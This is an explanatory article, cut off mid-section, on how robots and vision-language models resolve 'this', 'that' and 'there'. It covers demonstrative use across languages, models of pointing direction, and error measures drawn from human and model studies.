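# How robots and multimodal AI misread "this", "that" and "there"

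## What a robot must work out from "put that there"

Reference resolution means working out which object or place a speaker is referring to. Any machine that takes spoken instructions in a shared physical space has to do it, whether it is a household robot, a factory arm or an assistant on smart glasses. People in such spaces rarely describe things in full. They use short words like "this", "that" and "there", and rely on pointing, glances and what both parties can see to convey the rest.

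Suppose a person sits across a table from a robot. On the table are two white cups that almost touch, a blue cup, and a fourth cup further back. At the far end is a tray with some free space beside it. The person points across the table towards the white cups, says "put that there", and swings the hand towards the tray as the sentence ends. The robot must use those three words and its stream of camera images to work out which cup and which spot the person means.

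A referent is the object or place the speaker means. Here, "that" refers to one of the white cups, and "there" refers to a spot on or near the tray. Both words are deictic expressions, which means their referents depend on the situation in which someone says them. "This" and "that" are also demonstratives, which are deictic words that single out a thing. A misresolution occurs when the robot chooses the wrong referent, such as the wrong white cup, or the tray when the speaker meant the space beside it.

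A deictic word can refer to something in the scene, which linguists call exophora, or to something already mentioned, which they call anaphora. If a person says "the blue cup is dirty, put that there", "that" most likely refers back to the cup, and the robot needs the pointing gesture only for "there". Deichler (2026), in *Spatially Grounded Communication in Embodied Agents*, notes that speakers shift fluidly between the two uses, depending on what they think the listener already has in view or in mind. The word "that" does not show which use is intended, so a robot has to consider both.

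To get from sound and image to a movement, the robot has to do roughly the following:

1. Recognise the speech and interpret the words. "Put" needs a thing to move and a place to move it to, so this command has two referents.
2. Find the speaker's arm and hand in the image and estimate where they point, which is harder than it looks.
3. Read the speaker's gaze and recall what the two have been talking about.
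4. List the candidates, meaning the objects and regions that could be the referent. If the robot's object detector merges the two white cups into one, no later step can separate them.
5. Combine the evidence into a belief: a probability for each candidate, all summing to one. For "that" it might be 0.5 and 0.4 for the white cups and 0.1 for the other two together.
6. Act on the best candidate, or ask the speaker first.

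Some systems perform these steps separately. *Pointing-Based Object Recognition* (2026) describes one that takes a single colour image, detects the objects on a table, locates the person's joints, computes a pointing direction, estimates depth, and uses image-captioning models to describe the objects. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and outputs text or image coordinates, may do most of this in one pass. It must still solve the same problems, but it is harder to tell where an error occurred.

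### Put-That-There

The phrase "put that there" comes from a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Put-That-There* (Bolt, 1980) described a room where the user sat about eight feet from a wall-sized screen and moved coloured circles, squares and diamonds around by talking and pointing. A small magnetic sensor on a watchband tracked the wrist, and a white "x" on the screen followed the user's arm. The speech recogniser had a vocabulary of at most 120 words and accepted up to five per sentence.

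Bolt's system used a simple method to resolve "that" and "there": it took the position of the "x" when the user spoke the word. The word worked as a "voice button", much like a mouse click. A user could say "create a blue square", pause as long as needed to aim, and then add "there". A user could also say "move that" without knowing what the item was called, or even what it was.

*The Intelligent Voice-Interactive Interface* (Schmandt and Hulteen, 1982) describes a later version in which the user moved ships around a map of the Caribbean. Schmandt and Hulteen assumed that speech recognition would never be fully accurate, so they used pointing to fill the gaps. If the recogniser caught only "move" out of "move that", the program identified the object from the direction of the user's arm. The program also checked commands against its record of the ships on the map. When several ships fitted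 the words, it asked "which one". It then outlined the ship it had chosen, so that the user could abort if it was the wrong one.

So by 1982 a machine could combine speech with pointing, check the result against the scene and ask when in doubt. It could do this because the hardest parts came free:

- The program had drawn every shape and ship itself, so its list of candidates was complete and exact. A household robot has to find the cups in a camera image, in whatever light there is, with some of them half hidden.
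- A line from the arm meets a flat screen at one spot. Across a table, the same line can pass just over one cup, clip a second and end at the wall.
- The user could see the "x". If the sensor was a little off, the user simply moved the arm until the mark sat on the right shape, and then spoke. This is probably the biggest loss in moving from the screen to the kitchen, where the speaker has no idea where the robot thinks the hand is pointing.
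- Mistakes were cheap. Schmandt and Hulteen's program could return a ship to its former position. A robot that has knocked over a full cup has no such command.

Some recent work brings back the cursor by having the user point on a screen. *DeicticVLA* (2026) uses a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns images and instructions into robot movements. The user clicks on the robot's camera view, and a segmentation model expands the click into the outline of an object or region. A click gives one exact coordinate, unlike a pointing arm, but the user has to hold a device and look at it instead of at the table.

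### How little the words carry

*Inter- and Intra-speaker Variation in Multi-modal Task Descriptions* (Gross, 2016) gives a good indication of how well a robot could understand instructions if it ignored the hand and relied on language. Gross recorded German speakers at two Munich universities while each taught short physical tasks. The learner had to watch and listen closely enough to pass the task on, and in most cases became the next teacher. *The OFAI Multimodal Task Description Corpus* (Gross and Krenn) describes the full collection, which also includes people teaching a robot.

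Gross analysed references to objects in two of the tasks, both with human learners. In the first, 22 teachers each got a learner to help carry a board with two handles around a table and lean it against the side. In the second, 16 teachers joined two pieces of tube and fixed the tube between two pairs of green holders in a box, while the learner mostly watched. Gross and a second linguist independently labelled the object the teacher meant by each expression, and they agreed almost completely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.918 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level).

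Gross then checked whether the words alone were enough to find that object, accepting a pronoun if a clear earlier noun gave its meaning. The words were not enough in 78.76% of references in the board task and 88.64% in the tube task.

Teachers said "the thing", "the whole", "it" and "here". In the tube task, even an ordinary noun was often ambiguous, because "the marker" could mean the green and yellow one or the red and yellow one. For one pair of green holders, the 16 teachers used as many as ten different nouns, including "barrier", "channel" and "appliance".

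The teachers usually did not describe an object fully when they first mentioned it, so a robot would need more than a good memory to interpret the short forms that followed. Only 25% of first mentions in the board task and 13.46% in the tube task contained enough information to identify the object, and four teachers introduced the board with a bare pronoun. Grammar was not much help either. German pronouns normally match the gender of the noun they refer back to, but 44.83% of the pronouns for parts of the tube did not.

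Yet two people watching the recordings nearly always agreed on what the teacher meant, so the information was available outside the words. Pointing and gaze supplied much of it. By combining both with the language, Gross could account for 75.22% of references in the board task and 50% in the tube task. Gaze contributed more than pointing. Teachers pointed at the object in only 13.27% of references in the board task and 10.23% in the tube task, where they often had both hands full. For the remaining references, Gross suggests cues such as which object the teacher is holding.

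Gross used a strict rule for these percentages, counting a phrase like "the green and yellow one" as underspecified because it had no noun, even where only one object fitted. The samples were also small, with 113 references in one task and 176 in the other, and Gross ran no statistical tests on them. People may also speak differently to machines. The six who taught the tube task to a robot left fewer objects unnamed, although they still used five different nouns for one pair of holders.

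However, *PoseRefer* (Deichler, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a larger and newer collection of about 4,200 references from pairs of people talking in virtual rooms. Forms like "that one" and "this one" made up 48% of the references, and about 45% came without a clear pointing gesture. A robot that waits for either a full description or a clear gesture will miss a lot of what people say to each other.

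### Counting the errors

Researchers score reference resolution in several ways. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the system's first choice is the right referent. Top-5 accuracy is the share in which the right referent is among its first five choices. Deichler's best system reached 31.9% top-1 and 60.2% top-5 accuracy. Each room held 42 to 61 candidates, so random guessing would have scored about 2% and 10%. On the table with four cups, random guessing would score 25% top-1, and top-5 accuracy would always be 100%.

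Angular error measures only the pointing step. It is the angle between the direction the system estimates and the direction from the same starting point to the true target. The same angular error causes a larger miss at a greater distance. An error of 10 degrees puts the line about 9 centimetres off at half a metre and 35 centimetres off at two metres. Either miss would be acceptable if the target were a sofa, but if it were one of two white cups side by side, even the smaller miss could land on the wrong cup.

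Many vision systems answer by drawing a box on the image. Researchers score the box by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two boxes cover. A common pass mark is 0.5, which can be too strict or too lenient. A box of the right size that sits 40% of its width too far to one side scores 0.43 and fails, although its centre is still on the cup. A box drawn around both white cups scores close to the pass mark against either one, although it doesn't show which cup was meant.

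Task success is the share of trials in which the robot does what the person asked. Users care about this measure, but it doesn't separate errors in reference resolution from other failures. A robot that picks the right cup but drops it still fails the trial. "Put that there" requires the robot to identify two referents. If a system gets each one right 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets both right only 64% of the time, even before it tries to grip anything.

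Success rates from different tests are therefore not directly comparable. *Intuitive Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) cites rates of 51% to 69% for a 2013 system that let people select objects by pointing. Deichler's rate was lower, at 31.9%, but nearly half of the references in that test had no clear gesture, whereas people using a pointing interface always point. The 2013 system also estimated the pointing direction from what it could see, while Deichler supplied exact body positions from motion capture and a complete list of the objects in the room, which no household robot has.

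Even within one test, the overall score depends on how the speakers refer to objects. Deichler's system was right 45.2% of the time when the speaker named the object with a full noun phrase and 23.3% of the time on forms like "that one", so the same system would score higher on a test with more full noun phrases.

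## What the words "this", "that" and "there" tell a listener

Even without the pointing hand, "that" gives a listener a little information. It doesn't describe the object, since a cup, a chair and a dog can all be "that". *This shoe, that tiger* (2019) describes demonstratives as words that encode nothing specific about what they refer to and serve to bring two people's attention to the same thing. But English speakers choose between "this" and "that" partly by where the object is. Linguists disagree about what else affects the choice.

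### Near and far from the speaker

According to the distance account, speakers say "this" for things near them and "that" for things further away. Experiments with English speakers have since narrowed "near" to "within reach". People say "this" more often when the pointing hand could touch the object, and if they hold a tool that extends their reach, they use "this" for objects as far away as the end of the tool.

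*Spatial communication systems across languages reflect universal action constraints* (Coventry, Gudde and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest test of this account, in which 874 speakers of 29 languages played a "memory game". Each participant sat at a table about three metres long. On each trial the experimenter put down a disc with a coloured shape on it, and the participant pointed at it and named it in three words, such as "this black cross". Participants thought the study was about memory for locations, and the experimenter quizzed them now and then to keep up the pretence.

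The disc was within the participant's reach (25 or 50 cm away), in the middle of the table (150 or 175 cm), or at the far end (275 or 300 cm). The experimenter sat beside the participant for half the trials and opposite for the other half. When sitting opposite, the experimenter could reach objects at the far end.

Every language had one word that speakers used mostly for objects within reach and another that they used mostly for objects beyond it. On average, 74% of uses of the near word were for objects in the first region, 18% in the second and 8% in the third. The three regions came up equally often, so for a listener who hears the near word and knows nothing else, the chance that the object is within the speaker's reach is about 74%. In a kitchen where most things are far from the speaker, the chance would be lower.

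English is less tidy than the average. Gudde, Collier and Coventry (2026), in *Spatial Demonstratives and Perspective Taking in English and Japanese*, give the figures for two of the languages. With the listener sitting opposite, speakers chose each word this often:

| Word | Within speaker's reach | Middle of table | Within listener's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| this | 65% | 22% | 10% |
| that | 35% | 78% | 90% |
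| kono | 94% | 2% | 1% |
| sono | 5% | 69% | 36% |
| ano | 1% | 29% | 63% |

In the English rows, hearing "this" raises the chance that the object is within the speaker's reach from 33% to 67%. Hearing "that" lowers it to 17% and leaves the middle and the far end almost equally likely, so a listener learns more from "this". In *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans*, Dong, Luo and colleagues (2025) found the same asymmetry. When they asked people to rate how well each word fitted objects at different distances, the ratings for "this" depended more sharply on distance. Coventry and colleagues suggest that English speakers can use "that" as a neutral word at any distance.

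Neither "this" nor "that" helps a listener choose between two objects at the same distance from the speaker. In the command "put that there", "that" makes it less likely that the speaker means a cup right next to them, but it doesn't indicate which of two white cups across the table they mean.

Speakers of the same language also differ a lot. Coventry and colleagues found significant differences between individuals in all 29 languages. When Gudde and colleagues repeated the English test with new participants, who now placed half of the objects themselves, the share of "that" for objects within reach fell from 35% to 13%. They could not tell whether the procedure or the people caused the drop. Either way, a robot with one fixed rule for "this" and "that" will suit some users better than others.

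The memory game probably makes distance look more important than it is in conversation. Participants only ever had one object to name, both people were already attending to it, and the experimenter asked participants to use all the demonstratives in their language. Little besides distance and seating could affect which one they chose.

### Shared attention and the listener's position

Peeters and Özyürek (2016) argue in *This and That Revisited* that the choice between "this" and "that" depends on how close an object feels to both speaker and listener, not on its distance from the speaker's body. The two people establish this closeness together as they talk. An object might feel close because it lies in the space between them or because it is familiar.

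Peeters and Özyürek cite Turkish, in which speakers use "şu" for something the listener is not yet looking at and "o" for something the listener is already looking at, so they have to keep track of where the listener is looking. They also cite an experiment that recorded people's brain activity while they looked at a picture of someone pointing at one of two objects and heard a sentence about it. When both objects lay between the speaker and the participant, the far word took more effort to process than the near word, whichever object was closer to the speaker.

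The memory game gives this account only modest support. The listener's position affected the choice of word in eight of the 29 languages, and the effects were small or very small. Spanish was not one of the eight, although an earlier linguistic study had described Spanish speakers as treating everything between two people facing each other as near. The game could not test the account's claim about attention, because speaker and listener always attended to the same object. Diessel and Coventry (2020), in *Demonstratives in Spatial Language and Social Interaction*, reviewed the wider literature and concluded that demonstratives are both spatial and social. That conclusion fits this evidence better than either account alone.

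Most of this work is about which word a speaker picks, but a robot hears the word and has to find the object. Chen, Tieu and Pérez-Leroux (2024), in *The Role of Gaze and the Semantics of Demonstratives in Referent Selection*, tested 31 English speakers on this task. An on-screen cartoon alien stood with three objects on each side. One side had a single piece of fruit, and the other had two more of the same kind, one nearer to the alien and one further away. The alien turned to one side and said "give me a", "give me this" or "give me that", followed by the name of the fruit, and the participant clicked on one of the objects.

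Participants nearly always chose from the side the alien had turned to, even when the word was just "a". When the alien turned to the single fruit, participants chose it about 98% of the time even if the word didn't fit, such as "this" for a faraway fruit. They chose it just as often when the word did fit. The difference between "this" and "that" only mattered when the alien turned towards the pair. Participants almost always took the nearer fruit with "this", and still usually took it with "that", though about 16 percentage points less often.

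Chen and colleagues conclude that listeners follow the body first and use the word only if more than one object is left. A listener who weighed both cues together but trusted the body much more would behave in nearly the same way. The evidence against this alternative is weak because it depends partly on cases where participants ignored the turn and then had two fruits to choose from. Only 13 of those cases involved "this" or "that". Either way, a robot should give a clear gesture more weight than the choice between "this" and "that".

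If there is no gesture, the listener also has to decide whose position "near" is measured from. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (Wang, Chersoni and Huang, 2026) tests this with written scenes. Two people stand at opposite ends of a long table with three plates of fruit, one at each end and one in the middle. One person says "eat this plate of fruit", the other eats it, and the reader has to say which plates are left.

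When the other person used "this" in the order, 62.5% of English speakers took it to mean the plate near that person, but 37% took it to mean the plate near themselves. Chinese speakers were better at switching viewpoint, with 86% choosing the plate near the other person. But they split almost evenly over the Chinese word for "that", even when they were the ones saying it. Speakers would usually point or look at the plate they meant, so errors on this scale are unlikely at a real table. But a robot taking orders is always interpreting someone else's words, so it has to measure "near" from the speaker's body, not from its own camera.

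### Two words or three

About half of the world's languages have two demonstratives, like English, and around 40% have three. The meaning of the third word varies between languages. In the usual description of Japanese, "kono" is for things near the speaker, "sono" for things near the listener, and "ano" for things far from both. Linguists call these the ko, so and a series, because related words such as those for "here" and "there" begin with the same sounds.

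Spanish also has three words, "este", "ese" and "aquel". Linguists typically class Spanish with Japanese as a language whose demonstratives depend on the listener as well as the speaker. But Diessel, in a 1999 book, described "ese" as a word for a place between the two people, not near the listener. Korean has "i", "geu" and "jeo", and Korean and Japanese speakers both take the listener's position into account. Yet for an object in the middle of the table, Korean speakers tend to use their far word, "jeo", while Japanese speakers tend to use "sono". A robot that learned a three-way rule in one of these languages could not reuse it unchanged in another.

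"Sono" works both as a word for middle distance and as a word for "near you", so the usual description of it is only partly right. In the table above, Japanese speakers used it for 36% of objects within reach of a listener sitting opposite, and for 69% of objects in the middle, out of both people's reach. When the listener sat beside them, its use for objects at the far end fell to 11%. Of the 34 Japanese speakers, five always used "sono" for objects within reach of a listener sitting opposite, 16 never did, and the rest switched between "sono" and "ano".

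### Turning the word into numbers

A robot needs these meanings as numbers that it can combine with other evidence. Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues (2023), in *実世界のマルチモーダル情報に基づく指示語を含んだ言語指示の外部照応解析*, a Japanese paper on instructions that contain demonstratives, give each series a region of space. Each region is a three-dimensional Gaussian, a cloud that is densest at its centre and thins out equally in all directions. The centres are as follows:

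- For ko, the speaker's wrist.
- For so, a point close to the robot on the line between the robot and the speaker's eyes. The team's later method, MIEL, which Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Take That for Me*, describe, puts the centre at the robot itself.
- For a, a spot out along the direction in which the speaker points. The further apart the speaker and the robot are, the further out it lies.

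The robot already has a map of the objects in the room, and it scores each one by the cloud's density at its location. The score is proportional to exp(−*d*²/2*σ*²), where *d* is the object's distance from the centre of the cloud and *σ* is the cloud's spread.

Suppose a Japanese speaker asks for "sono koppu" ("that cup") and the robot knows of three cups: one by the speaker, one by the robot, and one on a shelf far from both. The calculation uses a spread of one metre, centres the so region on the robot, and scales the scores to sum to one. For comparison, the last column uses an English-style rule that treats "sono" as "that" and measures only from the speaker. Its score is one minus the ko score, so it rises with distance from the speaker's wrist.

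| Cup | Distance from wrist | Distance from robot | Belief with so region | Belief with near/far rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the speaker | 0.3 m | 1.8 m | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| By the robot | 2.0 m | 0.4 m | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| On the shelf | 4.0 m | 2.5 m | 0.04 | 0.52 |

The robot picks the cup beside it if it uses the so region, the area near the listener, but mistakenly goes to the shelf if it uses the near/far rule. A system that translates the request into English before looking for the object risks making this error, because the Japanese words "sono" and "ano" both become "that".

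The so region would probably fit real speakers better if it were centred somewhere between the two people, as in the 2023 version, rather than at the robot. In the memory game with the listener opposite, 63% of uses of "sono" were for objects in the middle of the table and 33% were for objects within the listener's reach. Oyama and colleagues set the centres and spreads by hand, and they list learning them from data as future work.

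The 2023 system was tested in a mock home with 20 objects and 40 instructions. When it used the demonstrative, the type of object and the pointing direction, the robot found the right object all 40 times. Without the demonstrative it found 34, and without the type of object it found 21. The demonstrative itself may contribute less than the drop from 40 to 34 suggests, since the *ko* and *a* regions already use the position of the speaker's arm.

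### Do vision-language models use the words as people do?

Whatever a VLM knows about "this" and "that" comes from its training, since it has no hand-built regions. In *Evaluation of Multilingual Ability to Use Spatial Deictic Expressions in Vision-Language Models*, Watanabe, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) gave a version of the memory game to four open models, two Gemma 3 and two Qwen3-VL. They made 60 computer-generated images of a disc on a long desk, 0.25, 1.5 or 2.75 metres away. They asked each model to name the shape in three words in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, then compared the probability the model gave each demonstrative with how often people had used that demonstrative in Coventry and colleagues' study.

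The two Gemma models barely changed their choice of word with distance. The Qwen models did, but mostly not in the way people do. In Japanese, people switched from "kono" to "sono" to "ano" as the disc moved away. At all three distances, the larger Qwen model preferred "kono" and the other three models preferred "sono".

The researchers could compute an average gap between the model's word use and people's for 15 combinations of model and language. In 13 of them, giving every word the same probability would have come closer to human use than the model did. One of the two exceptions was the smaller Qwen model in English, which matched people closely at the two longer distances.

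These results need some caution:

- The models often failed at the easy part. They named the colour and shape correctly in only 12 to 50 of the 60 images, depending on the model and language, and the researchers dropped the rest. Some comparisons therefore depend on very few images.
- The study used a single prompt and fairly small models, so larger models or other wording might do better.
- It tested choosing a word, not understanding one. A model that almost never produces "ano" might still look in the right place when it hears it.

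Dong and colleagues also tested word choice, using seven models that included larger ones. Their images showed a boy and a girl on opposite sides of a table with four identical objects, and the task was to choose what one of them would say about a given object, such as "I prefer this one" or "you prefer that one". People were right 83% of the time and the best model, GPT-4o, 70.2%. The researchers also told the models in text whether the object was near or far. The models did about as well without the visual mark that singled out the object. This suggests that they relied mainly on the text, which a person talking to a robot would not supply.

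To test understanding, Wang and colleagues gave their fruit problem to five language models from 2025, without any images. The models often answered that all three plates of fruit were left, although someone had just eaten one. Qwen3 Max did this in 76% to 84% of the English cases that used only "this" or "that", while people did so in 1% at most. The models may have given this answer because they could not identify which plate the speaker meant. None of the three studies tested a robot's task of hearing "that", looking at the scene and choosing an object.

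### Why "there" is harder than "that"

With "that", the robot chooses from a list of objects. It may struggle to decide between two white cups, but a camera can find the edges of both. "There" is harder because it refers to a place, which has no fixed edge. In "put that there", it could mean the tray, the free space beside it, or one particular spot in that space. An object detector can list the cups but not the empty spots on a table. Oyama and colleagues' Gaussian model has the same gap because it scores only the objects on the robot's map.

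"There" on its own also tells a listener less than a phrase like "that blue cup", because it has no noun to give the type of object. Object type was the most useful of the three kinds of evidence in Oyama and colleagues' test. "There" has been studied less, too. Participants in the memory game named objects with phrases like "that red square", so we can only guess that "here" and "there" divide up space in the same way as "this" and "that".

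The word "there" doesn't specify where the intended area ends, so it is also unclear what counts as a right answer. Suppose a robot is placing a cup on a table, and its estimate of the intended spot is typically off by 15 cm in each direction along the table (one standard deviation). If the speaker would accept any place within 30 cm of that spot, the robot will succeed about 86% of the time. If the cup has to be within 10 cm, because it must fit between a tray and a plate, the robot will succeed only about 20% of the time, even if it always picks up the right cup. The word "there" is the same in both cases, so the robot has to work out how much room the speaker would allow.

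## Where a pointing hand points

When a speaker points while saying "that" or "there", the robot can search in the direction of the pointing hand. But it can estimate that direction by drawing any of several lines through the person's body, and these can end at different objects two or three metres away. People also have trouble telling where someone else is pointing, and psychologists have worked out much of the reason.

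### Two lines through one fingertip

A person who points at something distant usually holds the arm almost straight and moves the fingertip until it covers the target from their own point of view. The eye, the fingertip and the target then lie on one line, the eye-finger line. Someone standing to the side can't see what the fingertip covers, so they follow the shoulder-finger line, which runs from the shoulder through the fingertip. Both lines pass through the fingertip, but the shoulder is lower than the eye, so the shoulder-finger line is higher beyond the fingertip. As a result, onlookers tend to look too high.

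Herbort and Kunde (2015), in *Spatial (Mis-)Interpretation of Pointing Gestures to Distal Referents*, tested both halves of this explanation on 64 students. In one task, the students wore motion sensors and pointed at numbered squares on a pole one to three metres away. The eye-finger line explained 98% of the variation in target height, and the shoulder-finger line only 55%. In the other task, the same students looked at a computer-generated man pointing at a pole and clicked on the place they thought he meant. This time the shoulder-finger line did better, explaining 91% of the variation against 40% for the eye-finger line. (Both figures include a correction for distance, which comes up below.)

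The students almost entirely ignored the man's head. Tilting his arm by 10 degrees moved their guesses by 35 cm on a pole three metres away, while tilting his head by 10 degrees moved them by less than 1 cm. Another group could tell where the man was looking when the researchers asked them directly, so the cue was visible, but people didn't use it to interpret the pointing.

Geometry gives the size of the error. We assume the pointer's shoulder, at height *S*, is directly below the eye, at height *E*. The fingertip is at horizontal distance *d* from the body, and the target is at distance *D* and height *R*.

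1. The pointer puts the fingertip on the line from eye to target, so the fingertip's height is *F* = *E* + (*R* − *E*) × *d*/*D*.
2. The onlooker extends the line from shoulder to fingertip as far as the target, where its height is *S* + (*F* − *S*) × *D*/*d*.
3. Putting the first expression into the second gives *R* + (*E* − *S*) × (*D*/*d* − 1).

The onlooker's error is therefore (*E* − *S*) × (*D*/*d* − 1), whatever the height of the target. If a person's eyes are 160 cm high (*E*), their shoulders are 140 cm high (*S*) and their fingertip is 60 cm in front of their body (*d*), the error for a target 300 cm away (*D*) is 20 × (5 − 1) = 80 cm. For a target 200 cm away it is 47 cm, and for one 100 cm away it is 13 cm. If the finger touches the target, the error is zero.

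When the target is on a table, an error in height becomes an error in depth. Suppose the same person points at a cup 1.5 metres away on a table 75 cm high. The shoulder-finger line passes 30 cm above the cup and reaches table height about 1.3 metres beyond it. A robot that followed this line could end up at the tray at the far end, or miss the table altogether. Herbort and Kunde cite an earlier experiment with floor targets in which onlookers did overestimate the distance.

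### How far off people are in practice

People make smaller errors than the formula predicts, partly because they don't extend the arm in a perfectly straight line. In the 2015 experiments, guesses drifted back towards the height of the pointer's shoulder as the pole moved further away. Herbort and Kunde described this drift as a weighted average:

guess = (1 − *k*) × height on the shoulder-finger line + *k* × shoulder height

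The weight *k* reflects how strongly the onlooker expects targets to be around shoulder height, as they usually are. It was about 0.06 at one metre and 0.35 at three metres. In the three-metre example, if the target is at shoulder height (140 cm), the shoulder-finger line passes 80 cm above it, at 220 cm. The guess is then 0.65 × 220 + 0.35 × 140 = 192 cm, which is 52 cm too high instead of 80 cm.

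People also tend to point with the fingertip slightly below the line from eye to target. In the example, each centimetre the fingertip sits below that line lowers the onlooker's line by 5 cm at the target. The predicted error also depends on body shape, falling from 80 cm to 60 cm if the eyes are only 15 cm above the shoulders.

Herbort and Kunde (2016), in *How to point and to interpret pointing gestures?*, measured the error in 36 pairs of people. One person in each pair pointed at numbered squares on a pole one, two or three metres away. The other stood two metres to the side and wrote down the number they thought the pointer meant. The researchers split the pairs into three equal groups:

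- The first group got no special instructions.
- In the second, the observers learned the rule. The instructions explained that most people put the finger on the line between eye and target, told them to ignore the direction of the arm, and included a diagram.
- In the third, the pointers rested their head on their right shoulder and looked through the right eye, which brought the eye closer to the line of the arm.

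Observers guessed too high in every group and at every distance, and the error grew with distance. Observers who had no instructions and did not think of the eye-finger line themselves guessed about 20 cm too high on average across the three distances, while the formula gives 47 cm for the example pointer. Moving the head down to the shoulder reduced the error at two and three metres, as the two-line explanation predicts.

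Telling observers the rule reduced the error by only about 25%. Seven of the 12 informed observers mentioned the eye-finger line when later asked how they had done the task. Those seven guessed 11.6 cm too high on average, and the other five guessed 20.6 cm too high, the same as people who had never heard the rule. This suggests that some observers didn't follow the instruction, and that even those who did could not fully ignore the arm. But the groups are tiny, and people who didn't mention the rule may still have tried to use it.

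In a second experiment with 18 other pairs, the pointers looked at the target, closed their eyes and then pointed. This cut the error roughly in half, presumably because they could no longer line up the fingertip by sight. Asking them to imagine a stick extending from the arm to the target made no clear difference.

A robot can calculate the eye-finger line directly, without the human habit of following the arm. Herbort and Kunde (2015) recommend that machines use this line to interpret human pointing. But when a robot or on-screen character points for people, they recommend that it aim its arm the way onlookers will read it.

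### Where the onlooker stands

Pointers and onlookers may use different lines for reasons other than viewpoint, since only the pointer knows the target and moves an arm. Herbort, Krause and Kunde (2020), in *Perspective determines the production and interpretation of pointing gestures*, used virtual reality to separate viewpoint from these other differences. Their 24 participants saw a virtual woman standing two metres from a large screen. In some trials they controlled her arm and pointed it at a disc on the screen. In others her arm stayed still, and they moved the disc to where she seemed to be pointing. They did each task both through her eyes and from 3.5 metres to her right.

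Viewpoint had a large effect on the results, while whether participants were pointing or interpreting had only a small one. When participants looked through the woman's eyes, they used the eye-finger line for both tasks. When they saw her from the side, the heights roughly followed the shoulder-finger line, even when they moved her arm themselves. This suggests that a robot could use a simple strategy of reconstructing the scene from the speaker's viewpoint and finding what the fingertip covers.

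The two lines fit left-right judgements less well. When participants watched from the side, neither line fitted well and their answers varied more. Herbort and colleagues suggest that onlookers also consider what they see behind the fingertip from where they stand.

That may help explain why Bangerter and Oppenheimer (2006), in *Accuracy in Detecting Referents of Pointing Gestures Unaccompanied by Language*, found much smaller errors. Their participants sat side by side in pairs, with the backs of their chairs 168 cm from a wall. One person pointed at one of 70 small boxes printed in a row or column, and the other guessed which. For the column, guesses were 6.2 cm too high on average, or 2.5 degrees as measured from the pointer's shoulder. For the row, they were about 3.5 degrees off, towards the pointer's side. In a further experiment the averages were 1.8 and 2.5 degrees. Errors in opposite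 directions cancel out in these averages, so individual guesses could be further off.

Bangerter and Oppenheimer dispute the conclusion of an earlier experiment that people could tell some targets apart only if they were at least 15 degrees from each other. They argue that the experiment was flawed because it used only six targets. In such a short row, a target at the end has only one neighbour to confuse it with, instead of the two that a middle target has.

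The short distance to the wall explains only part of the gap between Bangerter and Oppenheimer's results and Herbort and Kunde's. With the body measurements used above, the formula predicts an error of around 30 cm at that distance, about five times what Bangerter and Oppenheimer found. Sitting next to the pointer probably also helped onlookers guess more accurately. If two people's eyes are at the same height and the same distance from the wall, the pointer's fingertip covers the same height on the wall for both. For the onlooker, though, it covers a spot too far towards the pointer's side, which is the direction of the error in the experiment. However, one result from 2015 counts against this explanation, because people who looked over a virtual pointer's shoulder guessed only about 3 cm lower than people who watched him from the side.

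Krause and Herbort (2024), in *Perception of pointing gestures in 3D space*, studied height and sideways direction together. Their 22 participants watched a virtual man point at a wall in 15 directions. They watched from just behind his right shoulder or from 2.3 metres to his right, and moved a cursor to the place they thought he meant. Height and sideways direction affected each other. From behind, for example, people judged the same upward tilt of the arm to point higher when the man pointed to the right than when he pointed to the left. Among guesses about the same gesture, those further to the right also tended to be higher.

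A robot that corrects height and sideways direction separately will therefore leave some error when it predicts how people will read its pointing. The drift towards shoulder height was also less general than the 2015 experiments had suggested. Guesses in this experiment also changed with distance, but when people watched from the side, upward and downward pointing sometimes looked more extreme at longer distances instead of less. A robot's designer therefore cannot copy *k* from the earlier work as a constant.

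### Pointing around the house

Participants in these experiments stood or sat in a fixed place and pointed at numbered squares without speaking. Kukier, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Pointing Gestures Used in Communication in Household Settings*, recorded a more natural task. They asked 34 people to teach a human assistant about kitchen objects on a table and to get the assistant to put fruit in a bowl. The participants stood about half a metre from the table and could speak freely but could not touch anything. A typical instruction was "put this round object in this concave object", spoken while pointing at the fruit and then at the bowl.

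The researchers labelled 476 videos of 15 of the participants by hand. Pointing with one hand appeared in 94% of the videos. When people pointed at a single object, they used the index finger in 54% of cases and the whole hand in 46%. Each person's habit was fairly stable. Nine participants mainly used the finger and six mainly used the whole hand. The eye-finger line needs a fingertip, and an open hand has no one obvious point to line up with the eye. Kukier and colleagues recommend that robots start with a general model of pointing and then adapt it to each user.

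Their study did not measure how accurately people pointed, so it can't settle which line works best in a kitchen. The participants were also young on average, all Polish, and spoke English instead of their native language, which may have changed how they gestured.

Outside the laboratory, people can also move closer to what they are pointing at. In Herbort and Krause's *Do pointers' choices of finger-referent distances reflect their representations of pointing accuracy?*, participants walked towards a map of invented cities and pointed at one of them. The closer together the cities were, the nearer people went before they pointed. Experiments that fix the distance therefore probably overstate how often pointing fails in ordinary life. But someone sitting on the sofa or carrying a tray may not move closer, and a robot is useful to such people because it saves them the walk.

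### Rays, cones and regions

Once a robot has chosen a line, it has to identify the object or place the line indicates. The simplest method is to extend the line as a ray and pick the first object it hits, or the one it passes closest to. This always gives one answer, but a small error in the line can change that answer from one cup to the next, and the result doesn't show that the choice was uncertain.

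A cone that starts at the hand and widens with distance allows for error, because every object inside it is a candidate. *Measuring and Reconstructing Pointing in Visual Contexts* (Kranstedt, Lücking and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment designed to measure the cone's shape. A cone with an opening angle of 15 degrees is 13 cm wide at half a metre and 53 cm wide at two metres, where it would easily contain both white cups.

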